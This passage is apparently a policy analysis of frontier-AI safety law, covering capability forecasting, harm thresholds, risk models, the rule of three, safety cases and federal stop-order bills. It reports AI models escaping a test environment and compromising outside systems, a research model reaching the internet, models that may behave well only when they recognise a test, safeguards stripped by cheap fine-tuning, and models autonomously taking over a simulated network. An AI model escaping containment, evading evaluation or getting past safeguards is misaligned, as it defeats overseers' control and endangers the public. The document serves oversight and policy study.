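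Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to find out how often performance followed a simple trend. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, did. On the other 28, performance jumped, fell as models grew, went up and down, varied too erratically to extrapolate or showed no trend. Small changes in method could also alter the trend. One test of common-sense questions showed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same collection of text.

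### How accurate the predictions have become

Hu and colleagues' 2026 paper, by the same three researchers and two others, reports much better predictions. They trained a small neural network to forecast a model's test scores from its earlier scores and its errors on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tests, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual formula was off by 3.56, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss.

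These forecasts began only after the network had seen the first 20 per cent of a training run, so they could not have supported a determination before training. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The average covers results from about half a point on one common-sense test to more than five points on a set of yes-or-no questions. The network also gave a range that should have contained 80 per cent of the actual scores. It contained 77.6 per cent, which is good calibration, but more than a fifth of the scores still fell outside it.

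*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) comes closer to what SB 1047 called for, because it predicts a large model's scores from smaller models. Its average error was 1.55 per cent for a model with 70 billion parameters. The method groups test questions by difficulty, extrapolates from the groups that improve predictably, and then estimates the score on the full set. This works for a general test, where the unpredictable questions are only part of the total, but it is less reassuring if those questions are the ones about nerve agents.

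Small average errors can also be misleading when the true score is close to zero. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures error as a share of the true value:

prediction error = |predicted score − true score| / |true score|.

If researchers predict that a model will complete a weapons task 1 per cent of the time and it does so 3 per cent of the time, they are wrong by only two percentage points. But that error is 67 per cent of the actual rate, and attackers who can try repeatedly will succeed three times as often as predicted.

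Researchers can already forecast a planned model's scores on many ordinary tests, usually to within a few points. To rule out a hazardous capability, they would need to show that a rare ability will not appear in a model larger than any they have tested. If every small model scores zero on a test of weapons-related ability, those results are equally consistent with the larger model scoring zero and with it scoring much higher.

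### Warnings during training

Some newer research tries to detect an ability shortly before it appears. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the internal mechanisms for an ability sometimes form before the model can use it. Researchers who monitor the model's internals may therefore notice the ability before it shows in the model's answers.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when an ability will arrive and counts the false alarms. Its forecasting system raised none in 18 training runs that the researchers designed so that the ability could never develop. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a system with a true false-alarm rate of 15 per cent would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising none. Missing an ability that does arrive is a more serious mistake for public safety than a false alarm, and these runs provide no evidence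 about how often the system makes it.

Predicting a model's test scores is not enough to predict the harm it could cause. To learn whether a model makes people more capable of causing harm, researchers must compare people who use it with people who do not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such studies can take months while new models appear week to week, and proposes using data on older models to forecast the danger of new ones. This would make the evidence available sooner, but it assumes that new models help people in much the same way as old ones did.

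### Abilities added after training

The determination also had to allow for later modifications, so even a perfect forecast of the trained model would not have been enough. In the April text, these modifications included further training, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it.

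The AI Alliance, an industry group, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that few if any models could qualify because such modifications "could introduce almost anything to the model". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had a similar worry about fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on new data. By June, the bill made the original developer responsible for versions of its model that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to bring a model under the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million of that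 total, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without giving it new abilities. A few hundred examples can teach a model to stop refusing questions about nerve agents, but they probably can't teach chemistry to a model that knows none. Brookings reported that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading openly downloadable model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer could therefore have dealt with much of the problem by assuming that attackers would remove every safeguard and assessing what the model could do without them. However, fine-tuning with 10^25 operations could add substantial knowledge. The AI Alliance's objection is sound for modifications on that scale, but exaggerated for the ones most attackers could afford.

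### Whether the proof was impossible

Caltech researchers called proof of safety "virtually impossible," and Brookings replied that the bill had disclaimed certainty. Both were correct, the researchers about what can be proven and Brookings about what the bill required.

Brookings was right that reasonable assurance allowed some doubt and that a developer would not have been a criminal just because its forecast was wrong. Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know is false, and Brookings quoted Wiener's statement that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". A developer also did not always have to show that its model would lack a hazardous capability. Under the April text, the protocol could instead provide reasonable assurance that safeguards would prevent critical harms from a model that had one.

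The researchers were right that the evidence was missing, and lowering the standard of certainty does not provide it. A person who sues for negligence only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, but still loses without any witnesses or documents. A developer planning the largest model ever built had a similar problem if it wanted to rule out a hazardous capability. It could not test the model before training it, and smaller models did not reliably predict abilities that appear suddenly in larger ones.

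The objection was therefore strong against the positive safety determination for frontier models. It was much weaker against the rest of the bill, because a company can build secure storage and a shutdown system without forecasting anything. Removing the exemption addressed most of the researchers' valid criticisms.

### Comparison with an existing safe model

One way to qualify for SB 1047's exemption depended much less on forecasting. Under the April text, a developer could claim the exemption if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than an existing model known to be safe. The existing model had to either hold an exemption itself or fall outside the bill and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that once one developer had qualified at some level of ability,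 others could rely on that for weaker models.

This is a sensible rule because people can test the existing model for as long as they like. Standards also would not have slipped from one model to the next, because if model B scores below model A on every benchmark, and C scores below B, then C also scores below A. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called the exemption an excellent way to spare harmless models, since a developer behind the frontier only had to point that out.

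The developer would still have had to predict that its model would be weaker than the existing one. Hu and colleagues' method for predicting which of two training plans would produce the better model was right 76.6 per cent of the time. A developer could be more confident than that if it planned a much weaker model, but could easily be wrong if it aimed for nearly the same level.

A more serious problem is that the benchmarks measured general performance. A model trained mainly on virology might do worse than the existing model at history, law and programming but better at designing a virus. Any comparison would have to include tests of the dangers the law lists.

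Comparison also cannot show that the first model to pass the frontier is safe, and that is where the danger is least understood. The exemption would probably not have helped many large developers either, because few would pay for 10^26 operations to train a language model that was worse in every respect than one already known to be harmless. It would have been more useful for specialised systems, such as a very large weather-forecasting model with little ability to answer questions in English.

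A legislature could revive the comparison in a narrower form by letting developers of clearly weaker models do less testing while still requiring them to protect those models from theft. If a model turned out to be stronger than forecast, it would at least be secure when its developer found out.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The harm described was far below the thresholds in the state laws.

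OpenAI paused work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

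These events are the best evidence so far that some duties should begin before release. A law covering only products on the market would not have applied to the July incident, because the models were still being tested. The remedies OpenAI chose also resemble the duties that SB 1047 kept after it dropped the exemption. Better containment and a faster shutdown help whether or not anyone has predicted what a model will be able to do.

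The incidents provide much less support for a positive safety determination. A developer could have known full well that its models were good at breaking into computers and still failed to contain them. A wrong determination would have made matters worse by removing the legal duty to take precautions.

OpenAI paused and improved its methods without any such law, but a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and the next company may decide not to pause. Senator Scott Wiener and the legislators Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois responded by asking the leading companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", according to Wiener's office. An agreement would reduce the disadvantage of pausing, although its strength would depend on how committed the least willing company was.

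### Reviews in stages

The International AI Safety Report warns that regulators who act before the evidence is clear may impose useless rules, but that if they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report in its later work on SB 53.

Staged reviews reduce the problem by requiring more evidence as more becomes available. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. A law could add earlier stages. Before training, the nerve-agent company would have to show only that its security and shutdown systems were good enough for a dangerous model. Partway through training, it would test the unfinished model and forecast the rest of the run, as Hu and colleagues do. It would then test the finished model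 to help decide whether to release it.

The company has more to lose when a review comes later. If a training run costs $1 billion, the company will have spent about $200 million by a review after the first 20 per cent, and all of it by a review at the end. Its staff would then be under pressure to read doubtful results favourably. Setting the conditions for stopping before the run begins would help, as would giving the decision to people who do not depend on the model's success.

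### Limits on how fast capabilities may grow

Governments could also limit the size of each step. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would affect what a company could build next. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced after the July incident, includes a related power to order a company to throttle an existing model's capabilities in an emergency.

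A growth limit extends the idea of comparing a new model with an existing one. The new model could be more capable than the last one studied, but only by a limited amount. Forecasts are generally more reliable for small increases in capability, and a smaller increase gives society time to find and fix weaknesses before the next one.

But a small rise in a general score can accompany a large rise in a dangerous ability. In the ten-step example, raising success at each step from 80 to 90 per cent more than triples success at the whole task. The government would also have to choose what to measure. A limit on computing would miss some growth, because developers can make a model more capable by giving it better tools, without retraining it. Test scores measure ability more directly, but a company could keep them low by putting less effort into the tests the government used. A limit on growth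 would therefore work best with frequent testing of the dangerous abilities themselves, including during training, so that officials could order a pause when one rose faster than expected.

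## Showing that a finished model is below the threshold

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of forecasting what it will do. The tests show whether the model can, for example, answer hard questions about viruses or break into a practice network. They don't measure the deaths or financial losses it would cause, so someone must use the results to estimate the chance of an event above the harm threshold.

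### From 50 casualties to a test score

Companies address the gap with capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as common to twelve developers' published safety policies.

Anthropic has two such documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, which obliges the company to follow it. The framework sorts models into tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

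*CB Threat Models* summarizes how Anthropic assessed its Mythos Preview model in 2026 and includes the full argument about known weapons.

| Step | Known weapons, Mythos Preview | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Nothing, apart from what counts as a serious injury |
| Threat scenario | People with basic technical training make and use a known weapon | How many would try |
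| Capability threshold | CB-1: the model can "significantly help" them | How much help is significant |
| Test result | The model saves even experts substantial time | Whether help on paper leads to success in a laboratory |
| Safeguards | Filters on conversations, access controls, security against theft | How often a determined user gets past them |
| Judgement | Catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible" | What probability the words stand for |

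Only the first row includes the number 50. The CB-1 threshold refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" without giving a figure, so an attack on 60 people or 60,000 could fit it.

*CB Threat Models* also reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic therefore could not argue that the model was unable to help a poisoner, and had to base its judgement that the risk was "very low" on the safeguards. The company still argues that its models lack the ability to help with new weapons.

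That second argument depends on where the company sets the threshold, and Anthropic reworded its threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording describes a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it may be substantive. A model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing any of them could meet the old description but not the new one.

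### A risk model with invented inputs

The nerve-agent company used a simple risk model when it compared its added risk with a probability limit:

added attacks per year = N × (p₁ − p₀),

where N is the number of groups that seriously attempt an attack each year, p₀ is each group's chance of success without the model, and p₁ is its chance with it. Multiplying the result by the harm per attack gives the expected added harm.

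Suppose the inputs are now as follows. All of them are invented.

- Groups attempting an attack each year: 10
- Chance of success without the model: 1 in 1,000
- Added chance with the model: 1 in 1,000
- People killed in a successful attack: 200

The model then doubles the existing risk, adding 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century, and an average of two deaths a year.

Now change only the added chance of success, which is the input that tests of the model are supposed to inform.

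| Added chance per group | Added attacks per year | One extra attack every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10 years |

A company could defend the first row as immaterial but would struggle to defend the last. Yet the same test result, such as "saves even experts substantial time", is compatible with all four rows.

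The other inputs are no more certain. If N, the added chance and the harm are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction. N may also depend on the model, since people who would never have tried without help may try with it.

Researchers have begun to publish models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine for cyberattacks. The researchers asked human experts, and language models simulating experts, how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They then drew random values from these estimates many times to produce a range of results rather than a single figure.

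The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters about a much larger disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These are opinions about an event with hardly any precedents, and experiments are the best check on such opinions.

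### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

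The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed them, a difference easily explained by chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

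This does not prove that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

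If we assume, for illustration, that this range applies to a whole attack, we can put it into the invented risk model. With ten groups and a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, a multiplier of 1.42 adds one attack about every 240 years. A multiplier of 2.62 adds one about every 60 years, and 0.74 makes attacks slightly rarer. The best available experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the AI models increased the risk at all.

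The trial cast more doubt on the forecasts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. They misjudged how hard the work was and how much AI would help, and published risk models rely on the same sort of judgement.

The results also go out of date quickly. The participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which several newer generations have since replaced. They received four hours of training in how to use the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

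### Anthropic's biology judgement in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Part of the evidence came from exercises in which participants had 16 hours to produce a plan with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders thought that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

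Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably remains below the threshold, but he complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have put it above, such as whether 30 days saved would be enough if 15 is not. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and doubts that it will catch a sudden leap before it happens. He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

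Anthropic made a similar concession in February 2026 about a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. It wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Without a stated test score, the people who read the results also decide what counts as crossing the threshold, so it does little to stop a company from setting the limit after the fact.

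A model can also score low because the test was weak. In a 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. The results of such tests show only the minimum a model can do, and an attacker more patient than the evaluators may get more from it.

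### The UK's cyber tests in December 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks is much less ambiguous. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The only instruction each model got was to take over the research department's systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

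The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the evaluators had disabled the safeguards that apply in public use. Zorz adds that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, that some Windows defences were off, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

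The test is unusually direct evidence about the state laws' cyberattack route because the models worked without human oversight. It is less direct evidence about the hospital attack, in which criminals gave the orders, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. What the models did in the test also falls well short of the harm threshold. Taking over a network is one step towards $1 billion in property damage or 51 casualties, and whether the harm reaches that level depends on whose network it is and how fast the owners recover.

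The price of an attempt may matter as much as the success rate. At $168 each, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts. In a risk model, a low price raises both the number of attacks an attacker can afford and the chance that each attack succeeds.

Other tests of the same model produce different numbers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test run with OpenAI in which the model attempted 226 challenges on real systems. It solved 86, or 38 per cent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither 38 per cent nor 100 per cent can be taken as the model's chance of breaking into a hospital. To choose between them, an assessor would have to know which test a typical hospital network most resembles.

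A finding that one model is safe also soon becomes a poor guide to later models. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its earlier, weaker network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Within eight months, two models were completing a much harder network on every attempt.

### How far safeguards can carry the argument

Once a model has the dangerous ability, the risk to the public depends on its safeguards and who can access it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a capability test would give both the same score. But anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

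OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, ten would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers high-risk, which should catch some people who keep trying.

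Safeguards can also fail for reasons no such test would find. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, for eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had been off in conversations with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the company's report. Contractors are a far smaller group than the public, so the gap may have caused no harm. But a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its assessment for the worse. A risk model that included the chance of getting past the filter would have been wrong for all those conversations, however carefully that chance had been measured.

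### The 3/n rule

Suppose evaluators run a test n times and the dangerous result never occurs. If its true probability in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n.

If a model shows no failures in n independent tests, the statistical rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Those tests alone cannot justify a tighter limit at that confidence level.

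| Runs with no dangerous result | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

So a model that failed 12 times in a row to break into a network might still succeed in one attempt out of five. (At n = 12 the approximation is rough, and the table gives the exact figure.)

Experiments with people are far more expensive. The invented risk model depended on whether a group's chance of success was 1 in 1,000 or 2 in 1,000. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would need about 23,500 people in each arm. Hong and colleagues had 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other.

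Engineers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined it for software held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that the software meets this limit. Even with ten thousand copies running day and night, that would take 34 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming this would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

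Even three million clean runs would prove less about AI misuse than the table suggests. The rule applies only if the tests resemble real use, as when evaluators draw requests at random from those that users send. But attackers deliberately look for weak points, and a wording that appears once in ten million ordinary requests can become common after someone posts it online.

The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models were shown a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but one that behaved well only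 when it recognised a test could pass any number of runs, and the rule of three would then describe only its conduct in tests. Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by training a model directly on the dangerous task to bring out an ability it might be hiding.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case partly avoids the limit by replacing one impossible test with several feasible ones. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between arguments that a model can't do the harm, that outside controls would prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted not to do it. The nerve-agent company's own tests rule out the first kind, so the company would have to rely mainly on arguments about controls.

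A developer might claim that a would-be poisoner has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the filters, a 1 in 10 chance of evading the staff who monitor accounts, and a 1 in 100 chance of then completing the laboratory work. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Testing that figure directly would take 300,000 trials without a success, but testing the three steps separately would take only about 300, 30 and 300.

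Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that they are independent, as it did for Butler and Finelli's aircraft software. Someone clever enough to defeat the filters is probably better than average at avoiding notice and at chemistry. If 1 in 100 people get past the filters, and those people have a 1 in 2 chance of escaping the monitors and a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding in the laboratory, the total is 1 in 2,000, fifty times the 1 in 100,000 calculated by assuming independence. A good safety case would state the assumption and give evidence for it, so that a critic could challenge it, which a rating of "low" doesn't allow.

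A safety case can only cover dangers its writers have thought of, and writers who expect a system to be safe usually conclude that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the fault that probably destroyed the aircraft.

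Independent review helps only if the reviewer has a standard to judge the model against. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyzes OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, points out that experts have no agreed methods for evaluating cyber or weapons capabilities, let alone loss of control. Anthropic's current policy recommends that every developer above certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company itself makes no commitment to do so that would bind it regardless of what its competitors do.

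None of the three state laws requires a safety case either. If a company published one, an attorney general who suspected it was misleading could check whether the company had really run 300 tests of its filters and whether it knew of users who had got past them.

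## When the government may stop a model

The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can seek penalties when a developer breaks their states' AI laws, but those laws don't let any official take a model off the market because it is dangerous. Several federal proposals would allow stop orders, which are orders from an official or a court that block a model's release or use. Two of the proposals would let officials issue an order only if the harm they fear exceeds California's harm threshold, so the threshold would limit the government as well as the developer.

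Suppose a company has released a model, and the best available estimate gives it a 10 per cent chance of enabling a biological attack that kills 1,000 people within the next two years. That death toll is about 20 times the threshold, but whether the government could stop the model also depends on how imminent the harm must be, who decides, and who has to prove what.

Congress had passed none of the proposals by 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

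### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the bill's conditions for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. The harm must exceed California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill adds the word "imminent" to California's definition.

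According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would weigh the technical evidence afresh, whereas judges reviewing a federal agency's decision often ask only whether it was reasonable. If the department's virologists and the company's seemed equally convincing, the department would lose.

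The draft also requires the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it does not require the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model in use. Because of that omission, only the company's lawyers could cite the statute when arguing about which harms count, though a sensible judge would presumably consider the danger to the public anyway, since the case is about a catastrophe.

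Calvin's more serious objection is that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Now, a state attorney general could at least try to persuade a court that a model is a public nuisance.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the rules for evaluators, who would need no licence and could certify themselves. He expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Evaluators must report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, but if a developer hires a lax evaluator, the department may never learn of the danger it must prove to issue a stop order.

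Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that the draft was too rigid because the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. She thought a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim also quotes, thought the draft showed that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against the company than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

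Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other issues. The revision could resolve Calvin's point about state courts, but Cimino did not commit the company to dropping the imminence requirement or giving the department's experts more weight in court.

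### The case for a high bar

In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

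The government used a less formal version of the same power with OpenAI. At the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. No statute set a harm threshold for either the request or the approval.

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to answer before a neutral decision-maker. Stopping a model that earns $10 billion a year would cost its developer about $1.2 billion in revenue over 45 days, and customers may have built their own products on it. An official could also use the power to punish a company for criticising the government, and claim to be acting for safety. A fixed threshold, a written case and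 an independent judge all make that harder. Hashim opposes Anthropic's draft but accepts that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company.

But due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy food it judged unfit to eat before holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court held that how much procedure is due depends on the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the public interest. When the public interest is in preventing 1,000 deaths, an immediate but temporary order followed by a prompt hearing could well be fair. Due process is therefore a stronger argument for having an independent judge review the order than for making the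 government wait for that review before it acts.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft but gives officials much more power. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model without going to court if the model's development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

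The bill's list of routes to harm is also a little wider than California's. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons route and covers any help that is "not publicly available", whether or not it is expert-level. The earlier hospital attack, which criminals directed throughout, would be much more likely to count under this bill.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too urgent. The timetable is then as follows:

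- The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- The order lapses after 45 days at the latest, or 7 days after the hearing decision, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it after making a new finding based on current facts.

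At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also decides whether the government has met that burden. A federal court in Washington may later overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A judge who disagrees with the order must still uphold it if the Secretary reached it reasonably from the evidence.

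Courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer claims the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no judge will examine the evidence. The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted less than a month, so a stop of that length could begin and end without judicial review. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, which limits abuse but does not compensate the developer.

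The bill also protects developers by making this procedure the only one that any federal official, including the President, may use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as a cyber threat below the threshold.

Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

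### "Acceptable" risk in the FRONTIER Act

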